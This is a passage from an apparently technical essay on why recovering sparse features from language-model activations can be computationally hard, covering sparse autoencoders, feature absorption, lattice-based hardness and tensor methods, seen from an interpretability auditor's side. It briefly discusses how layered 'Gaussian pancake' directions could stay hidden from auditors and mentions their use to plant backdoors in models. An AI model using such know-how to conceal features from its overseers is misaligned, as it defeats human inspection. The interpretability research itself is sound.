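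Letting the feature values vary slightly changes the minimum error by at most 28/(3N³), which is less than the gap of at least 16/N³ between the errors for cuts of different density. An algorithm that got close enough to the minimum would therefore reveal the densest cut, which is NP-hard to find. By the theorem, no algorithm can get within ε of the smallest error in time polynomial in N, m and 1/ε, unless P = NP.

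### Why these instances are unlike a trained network's activations

The proof requires extreme precision. In the example, the squared lengths of the four activations add up to about 39 billion, while the errors of the best and second-best cuts differ by about 1.3. An auditor satisfied with a dictionary that accounts for 99.9% of the squared length would not have to solve the puzzle. The theorem limits how small the absolute error can be, but fast algorithms with a small relative error remain possible.

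The construction also never produces more activations than dimensions, because a connected graph with N vertices has at least N − 1 edges. By contrast, an auditor of a language model can easily collect millions of activations in a few thousand dimensions.

More importantly, no sparse features generated these activations, so there are no true directions to recover, only a best fit. Even the best pair of directions for the square leaves half the squared length in the four edge neurons unexplained. Suppose instead that two features had produced the data, with exactly one active at a time and no noise. Every activation would then be a multiple of one of two directions, and the auditor could find both by sorting the activations into parallel groups. The same method would work for a million directions, even though the problem is NP-hard on arbitrary data.

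Tillmann's square case is also easy on suitable planted data, meaning data generated from a hidden true solution. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) gives an algorithm with provable guarantees when the feature values follow a random sparse model. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) does so for some dictionaries with more features than dimensions, provided the directions overlap little. Bhaskara and Tai observe in *Approximate Guarantees for Dictionary Learning* (2019) that most known guarantees need both small overlaps and at least partly random feature values. A trained network may have neither. The worst-case theorems imply that a guarantee of success has to rely on something about how the activations arise, but they are not direct evidence that the network's features are hard to find.

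### When the best dictionary is the wrong one

Finding the minimum of an objective only helps an auditor if the minimum is the true dictionary. Suppose a network has one feature for dogs and another for border collies, with perpendicular directions w_1 and w_2 of length 1. An ordinary dog produces the activation w_1, and a border collie produces w_1 + w_2. With the true dictionary, describing a border collie takes two active features, with values adding up to 2. If we replace w_2 with the direction of length 1 halfway between w_1 and w_2, a border collie needs only one feature, with value √2 (about 1.41). The fit is still exact, and both the number of active features and the ℓ1 penalty are lower.

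An algorithm with unlimited computing time would therefore choose the wrong dictionary. Its "dog" feature would not activate on border collies, and an auditor who trusted it would conclude that the network does not represent border collies as dogs. Interpretability researchers call this feature absorption. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives the general condition that, at an optimum of the ℓ1 objective, no feature is active only when some other feature is also active. Hierarchies like this one break the condition, so dictionary learning splits them even if the network represents them faithfully. In one case, a small sparse autoencoder had a single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, and larger ones had separate features for digits, letters and encoded ASCII text.

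Larger dictionaries don't solve this problem. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* shows that, in the limit of very wide dictionaries, each ray of data gets its own feature, much as in the trivial solution with one direction per activation. In theory, having at least N(N + 1)/2 directions for N activations helps computationally, because one can then rewrite the ℓ1 problem as a convex one, whose local minima are all global. But ten million activations would require 5 × 10^13 directions, and even checking whether a proposed solution satisfies the convex problem's constraints is NP-hard.

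In other cases the feature directions are not identifiable, meaning that the data do not determine them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if the two features always have equal values, the activations depend on their directions only through the sum w_1 + w_2, so any other pair of directions with the same sum fits equally well.

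### The objective that sparse autoencoders minimise

In practice, researchers train small networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in whatever direction reduces the error fastest. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the reconstruction error of several such methods in one form, the average over inputs of

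‖t − D σ(Eh)‖²

The encoder E computes a reading for each latent, which is a unit of the small network. The function σ leaves some readings unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The columns of the decoder D are the estimated feature directions. In a sparse autoencoder, the target t is h itself. In a transcoder, h is the input to one part of the network being studied, and t is that part's output. A crosscoder reconstructs activations from several sources at once, such as different layers.

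Tang and colleagues first simplify this objective by keeping only the inputs on which a single feature is active. For a fixed number of features, this approximation becomes accurate as each feature becomes rarer. But in the running case, where an average of 100 features out of a million are active, the chance that exactly one is active is about 4 in 10^42. Even in their synthetic benchmark, with 1,000 features that each fire 1% of the time, only about one sample in 2,300 has exactly one active feature. They list extreme sparsity among their limitations, and their theorems are best read as results about the simplified objective.

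That objective is piecewise biconvex. It is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed. When the decoder is fixed, it is convex in the encoder as long as each feature keeps activating the same latents. Optimizing either one alone is therefore easy, but optimizing both together is not. Training can reach a partial minimum, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not improve the objective.

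Their example has two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents, of which only the one with the largest positive reading may be active. The first latent has encoder weights (1, 1), so its reading is 1 for both features, and it reconstructs each as (1/2, 1/2). The second latent never activates. The total error is 1, whereas one latent per feature would give 0. Yet with these readings, (1/2, 1/2) is the decoder that minimizes the error, and with that decoder, a reading of 1 minimizes the error for both features.

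Tang and colleagues prove that partial minima with positive error are common. If an encoder can group the features so that each one activates exactly one latent and at least one latent responds to two or more, the objective has such a minimum with that grouping. Ten perpendicular features allow 115,974 such groupings.

Some partial minima are easy to escape, though. In the two-feature example, the shared latent's encoder and decoder directions can turn together from the diagonal to (1, 0) while the error stays at 1. The second latent can then take over the second feature, and the error falls to 0. Gradient descent will not follow this path by itself because the gradient is zero, but resetting the inactive latent can allow training to progress again. When Tang and colleagues reset inactive latents while training a sparse autoencoder on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the final error was lower.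 A problem can also have bad local minima without being computationally hard. *Spurious Valleys, NP-hardness, and Tractability of Sparse Matrix Factorization With Fixed Support* (2021) describes a factorisation problem that has them but that an efficient algorithm can solve.

The error can also be zero when the directions are wrong, which is a more serious problem for an auditor. In the simplified objective, this happens whenever the autoencoder reproduces each feature's direction correctly when given that direction alone, and many encoders and decoders do this without having a latent for any true feature. An extreme solution, which also works on the full objective, gives each neuron two latents, one for the positive part of its value and one for the negative part. In the running case, these 8,192 latents reconstruct every activation perfectly through a ReLU and reveal nothing about the million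 features. Sparsity rules out this solution, which uses about 4,096 latents per input.

The benchmark results fit this explanation. The 1,000 features share 768 dimensions, with about ten active on an average input. An autoencoder with a ReLU recovered none of them, but it used about 2,787 latents per input, so it had not found a sparse explanation. An autoencoder limited to 32 active latents recovered every feature, and raising the limit to 128 reduced recovery to 86.7%. With 1.3 features per dimension, this setting is much easier than the running case, but the results show that gradient descent can succeed on planted data despite the partial minima.

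Tang and colleagues also explain feature absorption as a partial minimum, which would make it a failure of training. Their theorem shows that an encoder can produce the absorbed pattern. However, the simplified objective leaves out every input with two active features, such as the border collie in the earlier example, which always activates both "dog" and "border collie". Absorption was the best solution in that example. If the same is true of real networks, better optimisation will make absorption more common.

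Their proposed remedy is to add a penalty that pulls some latents towards known feature directions, called anchors. On the benchmark, this increased recovery for one type of autoencoder from 84.9% to 87.6%, but part of the gain may be automatic because the anchored features count towards recovery. In another test, they report that anchoring recovered all 800 features, with an average best cosine of 0.44 between true and learned directions. The two figures cannot both be right if recovery requires a cosine of at least 0.9, the lower of the two thresholds they describe as typical. Anchoring also requires knowing the directions in advance, so an auditor searching for an unlabelled feature has no anchor for it.

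## Hidden directions that stay hard on random data

The hardness proofs for dictionary learning use activations that encode puzzles, but recovery can also be hard when the activations come from a simple random source. For some sources, recovery stops being hard once the auditor has collected enough activations, but for others no feasible number is enough.

### One direction that is not Gaussian

Suppose that an auditor has N activations, each a list of m numbers, and that they are pure Gaussian noise except along one secret direction u of length 1:

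x = a u + g

Here g is standard Gaussian noise perpendicular to u, and a is a random number drawn anew for each activation from a non-Gaussian distribution. The noise represents all the other features, since a sum of many sparse features looks roughly Gaussian. In statistics, finding u is called non-Gaussian component analysis. Detection means distinguishing such data from data that are Gaussian in every direction.

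Assume that a has mean 0 and variance 1. The activations then have the same mean and covariance as pure noise, so principal component analysis, which finds directions of unusual variance, cannot reveal u. A guess at u is again easy to check, by plotting a histogram of the activations' projections onto it. But the number of clearly different directions grows exponentially with m, so trying them all is infeasible at a width of 4,096.

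### Why shared moments hide the direction

The j-th moment of a random number is the average of its j-th power. Take any direction v of length 1 and let c be its cosine with u. The projection of an activation onto v is c times a plus independent Gaussian noise. If the first j − 1 moments of a are the same as a standard Gaussian's, then so are the first j − 1 moments of the projection, and the j-th moment differs from the Gaussian value by exactly

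c^j × (j-th moment of a − j-th moment of a standard Gaussian)

In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of about 1/64 with u. If the fourth moment is the first to differ, the discrepancy is about 17 million times smaller along a random direction than along u, and if the sixth is the first, it is about 69 billion times smaller. A search that starts from a random direction and tries to improve it therefore has almost no signal to guide it. Each additional shared moment makes that signal about 64 times weaker.

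Examining all directions at once works better. For the fourth moment, this method replaces each activation with the m² products of two of its entries. An unusual fourth moment along u then becomes an unusual variance along one direction of this m²-dimensional space. Estimating the variance in every direction takes about as many samples as the space has dimensions, so about m² here. For the sixth moment, the same argument with products of three entries gives about m³ samples.

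| Hidden value a | First moment that differs | Samples needed, roughly | At m = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1, equally likely | Fourth (1 instead of 3) | m² | 17 million |
| 0 with probability 2/3, otherwise +√3 or −√3 | Sixth (9 instead of 15) | m³ | 69 billion |

In *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace*, Mao and Wein (2021) analyse a fourth-moment method that matches the first row. They report that Dudeja and Hsu later solved the case in the second row with sixth moments. The hidden value in that case is zero two thirds of the time, so moderate sparsity alone does not guarantee an informative fourth moment.

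A random number with only r possible values can match at most the first 2r − 1 moments of a Gaussian, so two values hide the direction less well than three. For the computation needed to find the direction to exceed every fixed power of m, the number of possible values must grow with m.

### Evenly spaced layers

The levels need not match any Gaussian moment exactly. *Continuous LWE and Its Applications* (Song, 2023) studies hidden values that fall on evenly spaced levels, 1/γ apart. A bell curve determines how often each level occurs, and a little noise blurs the values. The activations then lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to u, which Song calls Gaussian pancakes. A parameter β sets the size of the noise relative to the spacing. As the spacing shrinks, the moments get closer to a Gaussian's. For γ = 128, the first large discrepancy appears only in polynomials of degree about 100,000.

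The layers come from a problem called continuous learning with errors. Each sample is a Gaussian vector y and a number z, where z is the fractional part of γ(y · u) plus noise. The solver must decide whether z depends on y in this way or is a random number between 0 and 1. Keeping only the samples with z close to 0 produces the layers, because γ(y · u) is then close to a whole number. The original problem, learning with errors, uses vectors of whole numbers instead of Gaussian vectors and is the basis of much recent encryption.

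Song proves that if γ is at least 2√m, and γ/β grows no faster than some power of m, then any efficient algorithm that detects the layers would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating standard lattice problems, such as estimating the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector. Cryptographers believe no such algorithm works on every lattice. At m = 4,096 the condition is γ ≥ 128, or about 51 layers per standard deviation in Song's scaling. This theorem, too, describes what happens as m grows.

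The proof turns a lattice problem into samples with a hidden direction. Every lattice has a dual lattice, the set of points whose dot product with every point of the original lattice is a whole number. The lattice problem is bounded distance decoding, as in the sparse regression result above, but on the dual lattice. We are given a target t = b + s, where b is a dual lattice point and s is a small offset, and we want to find b. We then take a random point y of the original lattice and compute the fractional part of y · t. Since y · b is a whole number, this equals the fractional part of y · s.

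The lattice of whole-number points in the plane, which is its own dual, gives a simple example of the cancellation. If t = (4.1, 6.95), then b = (4, 7) and s = (0.1, −0.05). For y = (3, −2), the dot product y · t is −1.6. Adding 2 to bring it between 0 and 1 gives 0.4, which equals y · s. Finding b is trivial in an example this small.

Each y together with its fractional part is almost a sample of continuous learning with errors, with s pointing along the secret direction. The only mismatch is that y is a lattice point rather than a Gaussian vector, and adding a little Gaussian noise fixes this. An algorithm that found the secret direction would therefore reveal s, and hence b. Song's full argument needs only an algorithm that detects the dependence. Regev's quantum procedure then uses the ability to find nearby dual points to produce shorter random points of the original lattice, and repeating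 the cycle eventually produces very short ones. Each round loses a factor of √m, so γ must be at least 2√m.

The problem is hard even though the data contain enough information to find the secret direction. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) gives an exhaustive search for a closely related problem with the same kind of secret direction, and it needs only about m log(γ/β) samples. Leaving out constants, with γ = 128, β = 0.1 and m = 4,096, the search needs about 29,000 samples but would take around e^29,000 steps.

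More samples don't help either, because the theorem covers every polynomial-time algorithm, however many samples it has time to read. A simple covariance test could detect the tiny remaining difference in variance along u with about exp(γ²) samples, but for γ = 128 that number has more than 7,000 digits.

Fewer layers are enough if we directly assume that learning with errors is hard. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) reduces learning with errors to its continuous version. If the original problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, the continuous one is hard even when γ is a very small power of m. If the original takes close to exponential time, as cryptographers generally believe, γ need only be slightly larger than √(log m). That is almost the smallest value possible, because at γ = √(log m), exp(γ²) equals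 m and the covariance test becomes feasible.

### Finding the layers when there is no noise

Without noise, the layers are easy to find. Suppose that every activation lies exactly on a layer, so that γ(x · u) is a whole number for each one. The auditor knows neither u nor the whole numbers. But any m + 1 vectors in m dimensions are linearly dependent, so the auditor can compute coefficients c_1, …, c_(m+1), not all zero, for which the weighted sum of the activations is zero. Taking the dot product of this sum with γu gives

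c_1 z_1 + c_2 z_2 + … + c_(m+1) z_(m+1) = 0

where the z's are the unknown whole numbers. Since the c's come from random data, practically no other list of moderately sized whole numbers satisfies this equation, apart from multiples of the right one. Once the auditor has the z's, finding u only requires solving a system of linear equations.

In one dimension, Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor can do this, for example by finding that 0.6 and −1.5 are 2 and −5 steps of length 0.3. In higher dimensions, the tool is the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, which takes any basis of a lattice and efficiently produces one with fairly short vectors. One can build a lattice in which the list of z's corresponds to an unusually short vector, which LLL then finds.

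This result surprised many researchers because it also covers a problem they had thought was hard. When the hidden value is +1 or −1, the best earlier efficient algorithms needed about m² samples, and several kinds of lower bound suggested that this was the limit. Zadik, Song and colleagues (2022) prove in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* that LLL finds the direction from m + 1 samples, and that no method can reliably do so from m − 1. At m = 4,096, this reduces the requirement from about 17 million samples to 4,097.

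The method depends on whole-number relations that are almost exact. Zadik and colleagues note that noise as small as one over a power of m makes it fail. Diakonikolas and Kane independently found a version that tolerates noise exponentially small in m, using 2m samples. But for m = 4,096, even a noise level of e^−4096 requires accuracy to nearly 1,800 decimal places, while computers usually store activations to between two and seven significant digits. An auditor of a real network therefore could not rely on LLL, even if the network's features had exact levels in principle.

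### Sparse features and the number of samples

A sparse hidden value behaves very differently. Here a is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise comes from a Gaussian with variance 1/p, so its overall variance is still 1. If the activations are arranged in a table with N rows and m columns, the feature's values on the N inputs are a weighted sum of the columns. Most of these values are zero, so finding u amounts to finding a sparse vector planted in an otherwise random subspace.

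The spectral method of Mao and Wein uses the fact that an activation is unusually long when a rare feature fires. It gives each activation a weight according to how far its squared length exceeds the average, computes a weighted covariance matrix, and takes the leading eigenvector as its estimate of u. They prove that this works when

m p ≪ √N

provided that N is also much larger than m and than 1/p. The symbol ≪ hides powers of log N. When mp is much larger than √N, they prove that a broad class of methods, the low-degree methods explained below, cannot even detect the feature, and they conjecture that no efficient algorithm can find it.

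Squaring both sides gives a requirement on the number of samples, N ≫ (mp)². For a feature that fires on 10% of inputs, (mp)² is about 168,000 at m = 4,096. An auditor with 50,000 activations might therefore have enough information to find the feature but no efficient way to do it. Collecting a few million more would remove the problem. At a firing rate of 1/√m, or one input in 64, (mp)² falls to m. For rarer features, the computational requirement is lower than the basic need for more samples than dimensions, so it adds no further barrier.

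The features in the running example fire once in 10,000 inputs, so mp is about 0.41. With ten million activations, √N is about 3,160, and the condition holds by a factor of more than 7,000. In practice, the auditor would only need enough samples for the feature to fire repeatedly.

That figure is too optimistic because the model has no noise along u. In the running case, interference from the other features has a variance of about 0.024 along any feature's direction, while the feature itself contributes only 0.0001. Scaled to variance 1, the reading has a fourth moment of about 3.17, very close to the Gaussian value of 3. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the same comparison of signal with noise now requires √N to exceed nk/m, which is about 24,400. N must therefore be around 600 million activations, 60 times the ten million assumed above. This is still realistic for a language model, which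 produces an activation for every token of text.

The calculation treats the other 999,999 features as Gaussian noise, but they are just as sparse as the target feature, and each contributes equally to the weighted covariance matrix. When the feature directions are random, these contributions add up to nearly the same amount in every direction, so no eigenvector stands out. An auditor would need a fourth-moment method that can separate many features at once. Such methods exist under suitable assumptions, and the number of samples they require also grows only as a power of m.

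Both the sparse feature and the layers can be hard to find in a given set of activations, but only the sparse feature gets easier at a reasonable rate as the set grows. If the width doubles and the firing rate stays fixed, finding the sparse feature takes four times as many samples. For layers at γ = 2√m, doubling the width squares the number of samples required, which already has thousands of digits.

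### How much the evidence is worth

The evidence of hardness for the layers is a reduction, so it applies to all efficient algorithms if the lattice assumption holds. For the planted sparse vector, Mao and Wein prove a narrower result: tests based on low-degree polynomials fail. Such a test computes a polynomial of the data and compares its value with a threshold. The polynomial's degree may grow like the logarithm of the problem's size, or slightly faster.

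*Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) shows how low-degree polynomials can imitate a test based on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. Suppose that noise alone gives 4,096 eigenvalues between −1 and 1, and that a hidden feature adds one at 1.1. The sum of the 88th powers of the eigenvalues is a polynomial of degree 88 in the matrix entries. Noise contributes at most 4,096 to this sum and the feature adds 1.1^88, or about 4,400, so a sum above 4,096 reveals the feature. Many other standard methods also have low-degree approximations.

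Wein lists dozens of problems in which low-degree polynomials start to fail at the same point as the best known efficient algorithms. Hopkins formalized this pattern in 2018, conjecturing that for sufficiently symmetric and noisy detection problems, no efficient algorithm succeeds where low-degree polynomials fail. The noise condition is essential because LLL solves the noiseless ±1 problem with fewer samples than the approximately m² that low-degree polynomials need. Solving linear equations by elimination is a similar exception. Mao and Wein chose Gaussian values for their lower bound to avoid the LLL exception, since LLL relies on discrete values.

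Buhai and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2025, even for noisy problems, with a construction based on error-correcting codes. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives a much more natural counterexample. The data points vary widely in length and look the same in every direction, but in the planted version a small fraction of them are exactly zero. In one setting with 4,096 dimensions, that fraction is 1/64 and the solver gets about 530 points, of which roughly eight are zero. An algorithm can detect this by checking the points one by one. But polynomials of degree up to about √m/log m cannot reliably tell the two versions apart, which by the usual rule would suggest that the problem is hard even for algorithms much slower than polynomial time. The simple check also works when the points are slightly perturbed and some are replaced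 by ordinary ones.

This weakens the argument that finding a planted sparse vector is hard because low-degree methods fail, but it doesn't suggest a better algorithm. Jia and Vijayaraghavan say that their problem differs from non-Gaussian component analysis, which they still regard as hard. In their construction, almost every direction is non-Gaussian, whereas the auditor's problem has only one such direction. Their algorithm works because many points lie in a tiny region, and nothing similar happens when a single coordinate of a Gaussian vector is unusual. A cautious auditor should still treat the √N threshold as the limit of known methods, not as a guarantee that a feature will stay hidden.

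Statistical-query bounds are another common form of evidence. They apply to algorithms that never see individual data points and can only ask for the average of a function over the data. An adversary may change each answer by about as much as chance fluctuations would. For example, Gupte and colleagues cite a proof that any such algorithm needs about m^g queries for mixtures of g Gaussians in m dimensions, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

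These bounds can be much too pessimistic, according to Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) in *High-Dimensional Statistics*. In their example, the task is to recover a signal from noisy four-dimensional arrays of numbers with side p. Efficient statistical-query algorithms need about p³ samples when the arrays are symmetric and p⁴ when they are not, but ordinary spectral methods need only about p². For a side of 4,096, spectral methods need about 17 million samples instead of at least 69 billion. They can beat the bound because they need to tolerate only random fluctuations, the only kind in real data, rather than fluctuations chosen by an adversary.

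All the evidence points to hardness for the layers. Song also proves low-degree and statistical-query bounds for them, which indicate that algorithms need nearly exponential time unless they have an astronomical number of samples. But the low-degree bound holds even without noise, where LLL is fast, so the main evidence for hardness is the reduction from lattice problems.

### Whether a network's feature could look like this

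The sparse features in the running case are zero on almost every input, while a layered feature takes a different level on nearly every input and is almost never exactly zero. A count or a position in a text might have evenly spaced levels, but it would stay hidden only if its values also closely followed a bell curve.

Superposition makes such a feature harder to store. At γ = 128, neighbouring layers are about a fiftieth of a standard deviation apart. In the running case, giving the layered direction the same variance as any other requires a spacing of about 0.003, while interference from other features has a standard deviation of about 0.16. This interference would blur the layers completely, so the network's own next layer could not use them either. A spacing larger than the interference would give the direction more than a thousand times the usual variance, and principal component analysis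 would find it immediately. To hide the layers, the network would have to keep all million other features almost perpendicular to the layered direction, leaving them 4,095 dimensions to share. With the wider spacing that Gupte and colleagues allow, the other features could overlap with that direction somewhat more, but still less than usual.

A network can compute a function with such a structure. Song and colleagues consider a single periodic neuron, which outputs the cosine of 2πγ(x · u) for an input x. A ReLU network with one hidden layer whose width is a suitable power of γ can approximate this neuron well. But they prove that for Gaussian inputs and γ of at least 2√m, learning the neuron from slightly noisy examples, even a little better than guessing, is as hard as solving worst-case lattice problems. Gradient descent is an efficient algorithm, so if no efficient algorithm can solve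 those problems, it cannot learn the neuron from such examples.

This argument assumes Gaussian inputs and examples that reveal nothing about the secret direction, but real training data may violate either assumption. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who chooses u first and writes the weights by hand, because that person can read the layers with one dot product. Cryptographers have used Gaussian pancakes to plant backdoors in machine-learning models.

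## Feature statistics that make recovery efficient

Sparse features are easier to find than evenly spaced layers because their values have an unusual fourth moment, which an auditor can estimate from a feasible number of activations. If the features are also independent, algorithms can find all their directions in polynomial time, even when features far outnumber dimensions. How much this helps with a language model depends on how closely its features match these assumptions.

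### The trace in the fourth moment

Suppose the feature directions in the running case are random, and each feature is active with probability p = 0.0001, independently of the others. When a feature is active, its value comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Statisticians call such values Bernoulli-Gaussian. The auditor picks a direction v of length 1 and takes the dot product of every activation with it. Each dot product equals the sum of c_i f_i over all features, where f_i is the value of feature i and c_i is the cosine between v and that feature's direction.

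Excess kurtosis measures how far this reading is from Gaussian. For a reading with mean 0, the fourth cumulant is the fourth moment minus three times the squared variance, and the excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance. Both are zero for a Gaussian. Fourth cumulants of independent quantities add up, just as variances do. A Bernoulli-Gaussian feature has variance p and a fourth cumulant of 3p − 3p², which is almost exactly 3p, so

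excess kurtosis along v = 3p(c_1⁴ + … + c_n⁴) / (p(c_1² + … + c_n²))²

Along a random direction, c_i² averages 1/m and c_i⁴ averages about 3/m². The sum of squares is therefore n/m, or 244, and the sum of fourth powers is 3n/m², or 0.18, which gives a background excess kurtosis of 9/(np), or 0.09. Along a feature's true direction, its cosine is 1, which adds 1 to both sums. The sum of squares hardly changes, but the sum of fourth powers grows more than sixfold. The excess kurtosis rises by about 3m²/(n²p), or 0.50, to 0.59.

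These figures are calculated for an idealised model, and nobody has measured them in a network. The feature's contribution is m²/(3n) times the background, or 5.6 times here. With 5.6 million features instead of one million, the two would be equal. Higher moments separate them more sharply. For the sixth cumulant, the factor is m³/(15n), or about 4,600.

With ten million activations, the standard error of the kurtosis along a feature's direction is about 0.06, which is accurate enough to check a proposed direction. Searching all directions takes more data. The earlier estimate of 600 million activations for such a search assumed that every active feature has the value 1. If the values are Gaussian instead, the fourth moment triples and the requirement falls ninefold, to about 66 million, again ignoring constants.

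### Climbing towards a feature

One search method starts from some direction and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the kurtosis. At each step, a feature pulls the direction toward itself with a strength proportional to the cube of the cosine between them. A random starting direction works badly because even the closest of a million features has a cosine of only about 0.08 with it, and the combined pull of the other features is much stronger than that feature's pull.

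A recorded activation is a better starting point because it already contains about 100 features. The strongest of these typically has a value of about 2.7, which gives it a cosine of about 0.27 with the activation. Since strength grows with the cube of the cosine, this feature's lead over the others grows at every step. By a rough estimate for 600 million activations, the first large step raises the cosine to around 0.5, and a few more steps bring it close to 1.

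Ten such steps take about 10^14 arithmetic operations. Different starting activations often lead to the same feature, so finding all million features would take around 14 million starts. On a machine doing 10^15 operations a second, the search would take about 16 days. This estimate is unproven, but it suggests that a well-funded auditor could recover independent sparse features at this scale.

### How many directions the moments can reveal

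The fourth moments in all directions form an order-4 tensor, a table of m⁴ numbers. Subtracting the part that a Gaussian with the same covariance would produce leaves 3p times the sum of w_i ⊗ w_i ⊗ w_i ⊗ w_i over all features, where each term contains every product of four entries of w_i. Recovering the directions from this sum is called tensor decomposition. A tensor of order 3 or higher usually has only one decomposition, up to renumbering and signs, whereas many dictionaries can share the same covariance matrix.

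When the feature directions are perpendicular, a classical method usually credited to Jennrich finds them from the tensor of third moments. It takes a random weighted sum of the tensor's slices, which gives a matrix whose eigenvectors are the feature directions. A correction based on the covariance extends the method to any linearly independent directions, but in superposition the directions are not linearly independent.

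Even when the vectors w_i are linearly dependent, the vectors w_i ⊗ w_i can be linearly independent. Each w_i ⊗ w_i lists all m² products of two entries of w_i, and over eight million such vectors can be linearly independent when m = 4,096. Ma, Shi and Steurer (2016) use this fact in *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares*. Their algorithm constructs plausible higher moments from the known ones by solving a convex optimisation problem, then applies Jennrich's method to the constructed moments.

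For order-4 tensors, Ma and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can recover up to m²/10 directions, which is about 1.68 million at this width and enough for the running case. The directions need not be random, as long as a small random perturbation has been added to each one, which rules out exact coincidences. The algorithm also tolerates small errors in the tensor. With third moments alone, the limit is about m^1.5, or 262,000 directions, and the proof requires the directions to be fully random. The method is still impractical, because writing out the order-4 tensor would take about 3 × 10^14 numbers.

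Wein (2022), in *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials*, gives evidence that efficient algorithms cannot go much further. He considers an order-d tensor formed by summing over random directions, one slightly stronger than the rest. Low-degree polynomials of the tensor's entries can find the stronger direction when the number of directions is well below m^(d/2), and fail when it is well above. The threshold for fourth moments is therefore about m², or 17 million. The decomposition remains unique up to the order of m³ directions, about 69 billion, so between these two thresholds the fourth moments determine the dictionary but no known efficient method can extract it.

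This evidence has the same weaknesses as the other low-degree results. Wein points out a trick that solves the noiseless problem, though a little noise defeats it. For example, if the directions have entries of ±1 and the strong one has weight 1.1, the other directions contribute only whole numbers to the tensor, so the fractional parts reveal the strong direction. The threshold also applies to only one order of moment at a time, and an auditor with enough data and memory could use sixth moments to look for more features.

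Detecting structure can be much easier than finding the directions that produce it. According to Wein, an algorithm can distinguish a random sum of directions from a Gaussian tensor as long as the number of directions is far below m^d. An auditor might therefore know from the moments that a layer contains sparse features but be unable to identify any of them.

### Algorithms that rely on sparsity

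Methods that assume the features are independent belong to the field of independent component analysis. Other algorithms rely mainly on sparsity and can tolerate some dependence among the features.

The simplest case is a square, invertible dictionary W, without superposition. The table of activations, with one column per input, is H = WF, where each row of F lists one feature's values on all the inputs. Since W is invertible, every row of F is a weighted sum of the rows of H, and *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* proves that, given enough random samples, the rows of F are the sparsest such sums. Its algorithm minimises the ℓ1 norm of uᵀH over weights u, with the constraint u · r = 1 for a recorded activation r to exclude the useless answer u = 0. Because r contains only a few features, the minimising u tends to isolate the strongest of them.

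If several features in r have equally large values, the algorithm cannot isolate one. A refined version therefore uses the sum of two activations, in which a feature present in both can have double strength. The proof allows about √m active features per input, or 64 at this width, and needs on the order of m² log² m activations, about 1.2 billion. Only about m log m, or 34,000, are needed to determine the dictionary uniquely. *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere* (2015) addresses the square case with a smoothed ℓ1 norm and studies its curvature over all unit vectors.

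This approach fails in superposition because 4,096 weights are too few to cancel the interference from 999,999 other features. The rows of F are therefore no longer weighted sums of the rows of H.

*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* recovers more features than there are dimensions by comparing activations with one another. If two inputs share no active features and the feature directions overlap little, the dot product of their activations is close to zero, while a shared feature can make it large. The algorithm builds a graph that links activations with large dot products. The inputs that activate a given feature form a cluster in this graph, so an input with several active features belongs to several clusters. Tests on groups of three or more activations separate these overlapping clusters. Within a cluster, the activations vary unusually strongly along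 the shared feature's direction, so their leading singular vector estimates that direction.

The comparison fails in the running case. If active features have values of ±1, two activations with 100 active features each produce 10,000 cross terms. The sum of these terms has a standard deviation of about 1.6, while a shared feature changes the dot product by only 1. The guarantee requires k to be at most a small constant times 1/(μ log m), where μ is the coherence. For random directions with a coherence of 0.11, 1/(μ log m) is about 1, and even the smallest possible coherence would raise it only to about 8. Comparing all pairs among the required 140 billion activations would also take our hypothetical machine about 2,500 years, leaving out constants.

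Practitioners had long used a faster method that alternates between estimating the feature values with the current dictionary and updating the dictionary to fit the activations better. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, explain why this can work even though the problem is not convex. If the true feature values were known, updating the dictionary would be a convex problem. The algorithm has only estimates, but when the current dictionary is already fairly accurate, they are good enough that each update still moves it towards the true dictionary.

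The starting error in each direction must be at most about 1/log m, and Arora and colleagues give a way to find such a start. Their sparsity limit is again 1/(μ log m), and they assume that the number of features is at most a constant multiple of the width. They remark that alternating methods do not seem to work much beyond this limit in experiments either. If the conditions held at the size of the running case, the formulas would give about 100 million activations, seven minutes per update and 19 days for the initialisation, ignoring constants and logarithms.

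*Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method* (Barak, Kelner and Steurer, 2014) removes the restriction on coherence by using higher-order moments. Readings along a true direction are occasionally far larger than their typical size, and high moments amplify these large values, which still occur when the directions overlap heavily. The method assumes that the odd moments of the feature values are zero, which is false for features that are always positive. Subtracting one activation from another makes each feature's values symmetric around zero, but it doubles the number of active features.

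Let τ be the fraction of all features active on an input. If τ is at most m^(−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, the algorithm of Barak and colleagues runs in polynomial time. If τ is only a small constant, it takes about m^(log m) time, which Ma and colleagues later improved to polynomial time. Both results treat the number of features per dimension and the desired accuracy as constants, but the exponents grow with both, so the theorems offer little guidance for problems of actual size. In the version by Ma and colleagues, an accuracy parameter of 0.1 would require moments of order 28 and about 10^101 activations in the running case, even ignoring constants.

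| Result | Dictionary | Active features allowed | Cost |
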